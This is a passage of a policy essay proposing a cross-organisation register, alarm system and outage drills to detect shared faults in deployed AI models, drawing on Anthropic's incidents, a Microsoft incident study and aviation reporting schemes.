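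But even the company that keeps the logs can rarely tell from them which answers were wrong. Anthropic admits that its 2025 tests missed the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not sent in as feedback. It promised more sensitive tests that would run continuously on the live service. About six months later, when users complained about Claude Code, neither the company's tests nor its staff's own use reproduced the faults at first.

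Microsoft has had similar trouble. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) analysed the company's incident records from June 2020 to February 2024. People, including engineers and customers, reported 38.3% of the incidents in its generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. The automated monitors also raised more false alarms for AI, 11.0% against 3.8%. Nearly half of those AI services were still in development or preview, so the gap may have narrowed since.

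A provider also has an interest in the answer. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, writes that Anthropic at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. The company eventually published a detailed explanation, but until then outsiders had no way to check its account. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) argues that developers have the fullest records, and that while those records stay inside the company, nobody else can analyse them or hold the developer to account.

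Providers also cannot see their rivals' logs, or those of firms that run their own copies of an open-weight model. If a problem in one building took down both Claude and Grok, or three companies' models made the same mistake, each company would know only about its own failure.

Logs therefore seem better for tracing a fault than for noticing it. The law could require a provider to answer an alarm within a day, stating how many accounts used the component and what the provider had changed that week. The dates of changes would be particularly useful, because Anthropic said it had lacked a clear way to connect complaints to its recent changes. If four reports about M arrive a few hours after an update, staff have a much stronger reason to suspect M.

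### Withdrawing a model on purpose

The forced withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 was something like an unplanned drill. The government's order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. It covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic had to switch the models off for everyone to be sure of complying, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

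*USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026), from the Estonian technology site am.ee, reports that when Fable 5 was suspended, new sessions switched to an older model or the user's default, sessions already open on Fable 5 ended with an error, and requests from other companies' software failed. A British minister said that the suspension had affected customers in the UK. Access later returned more slowly through the big cloud platforms, according to Happy Mag's *Anthropic's most powerful AI is back after an 18-day shutdown*.

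This was a mild test, because few organisations could have come to depend on Fable 5 in the three days it had been available, and Anthropic's other models kept working. Losing a model that firms had built into their products a year earlier would be much worse.

A planned drill could start with a few dozen volunteers. For four hours on a quiet day, their provider would refuse requests for one widely used model, and the volunteers would have to use their fallbacks. They would need a way to restore the model immediately if a patient or a payment was at risk. Some would probably discover, when something unexpectedly stopped working, that a supplier's product contained the model. The drill would therefore test the register and reveal dependencies that should be added to it.

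Organisations that volunteer for a drill should all switch to their backup providers at the same moment, to test whether those providers can handle the extra demand. A harder drill would leave the AI service running and put known errors into practice data, to see how long staff took to notice. Neither drill seems to have been tried across several organisations.

### Compulsory or voluntary, and what the law should protect

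The argument for mandatory reporting is that voluntary records can be badly incomplete. Abraham and colleagues compared the AI Incident Database, which is based on press reports, with the collision reports that California requires from companies testing driverless cars. From 2019 to early 2025, the state recorded at least one collision every month, while the database had none in 54% of the months. The correlation between the two monthly counts was only 0.123.

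This does not show that a well-run voluntary scheme would fail, because the database collects press stories and nobody asks companies to contribute. NERC had no legal power and still got nearly all the large electricity organisations to answer, but it had a deadline that everyone feared. A permanent scheme would lose members over the years, which would distort the counts of both M's users and faults.

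Registration and fault reports could reasonably be compulsory for organisations that run essential services and for the suppliers of their AI products, while near-miss reports stay voluntary. Aviation combines compulsory and voluntary reporting. *Beyond Predictable Paths* describes an EU regulation under which people in aviation must report some occurrences and may report others, while the authorities remove identifying details and avoid punishing the reporter. In the United States, NASA runs a confidential scheme for the Federal Aviation Administration, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble* (2025), which proposes a global database of AI incidents in finance, notes that pilots and air traffic controllers can report near-misses to the NASA scheme without fear of discipline, except for gross negligence.

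A law for AI could borrow the 1998 disclosure law's limits on using a firm's statements against it. A provider could abuse this protection by reporting a serious fault to avoid being held responsible for it, so the protection should cover only reports filed within the deadline and exclude faults the provider had already concealed.

Who receives the reports matters as much as the wording. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of ways to govern AI models in use, draws on aviation to argue for keeping operators, regulators and accident investigators separate, because otherwise operators tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them. By this standard, the FTC and the Justice Department would be poor hosts for the tracker.

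### One register or several

In the example, sector totals barely move, so ten separate sector trackers would all miss the update. But sector regulators already know their firms and can sometimes compel them to answer. A single new body would take years to build those relationships.

The two can be combined, because the alarm needs only numbers. Each sector's regulator would hold its own register, with the firms' names, fallbacks and times until harm. It would send a small central office the number of users and fault reports for each component code. The office would know that M had 40 users and four reports, and could sound the alarm without knowing who the users were. The regulators would then warn their own firms. This extra step might delay the warning by an hour or two.

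Holding only totals also reduces the security risk. A complete central register would show an attacker which model's update would reach the most hospitals, and which of those hospitals had no fallback. From totals, a thief would learn little beyond which components were popular. Small totals would still be a problem, since "one user of M in nuclear power" nearly identifies the plant. *Beyond Predictable Paths* suggests making categories broad enough that each holds enough reports. But merging M's versions into one category would hide the bad update, so the office would need some narrow categories and should not publish those.

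The office should warn M's users privately as soon as staff have checked an alarm. It could wait to tell the public until the provider confirms the fault or a fixed period ends, perhaps two days. In the example, publishing every alarm immediately would wrongly accuse somebody about five times a year. Small firms outside the scheme would get no warning if alarms stayed secret indefinitely.

CyberScoop reports a different proposal, by Terrence Kelly and Jessica Maksimov, to make AI a separate critical infrastructure sector, with CISA in charge of cyber threats to it. That would give AI developers and data centres the desk that CyberCash never had at the ICC. But the sector would cover only organisations whose main business is AI. The banks and hospitals that use AI would still report elsewhere, and someone would have to combine the two sets of reports.

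Small firms are the hardest to include. A dentist's surgery cannot keep a register up to date, yet the duplicate card charges came mostly from small merchants. *Operational Dependency & Concentration Risk*, a template on a personal website, sorts a firm's AI systems into critical, important and standard by how much would stop without them. Restricting the duty to critical uses would spare most small firms. Suppliers could instead report how many customers each product had, and the tracker could pay a sample of a few hundred small firms to report faults.

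### When to review it

The Y2K bodies closed while related problems remained, as GAO complained. A permanent tracker has the opposite weakness, since it could carry on for years with stale entries and bored staff. A review after two years would be long enough to collect some evidence. The organisers should choose the tests before they start:

- whether the tracker noticed any shared fault before the provider announced it
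- how many alarms turned out to be false
- how many register entries were correct when auditors checked a random sample
- how many unlisted uses of a model the drills uncovered

The faults that providers later disclose are a better guide to the tracker's value than two quiet years, which should not count as a success or as a reason to close it. For a bug like Anthropic's in 2025, reviewers could compare the day the tracker raised an alarm with the day the company began to investigate. If the provider is nearly always first, governments would do better to drop the fault reports and keep only the register and the drills.
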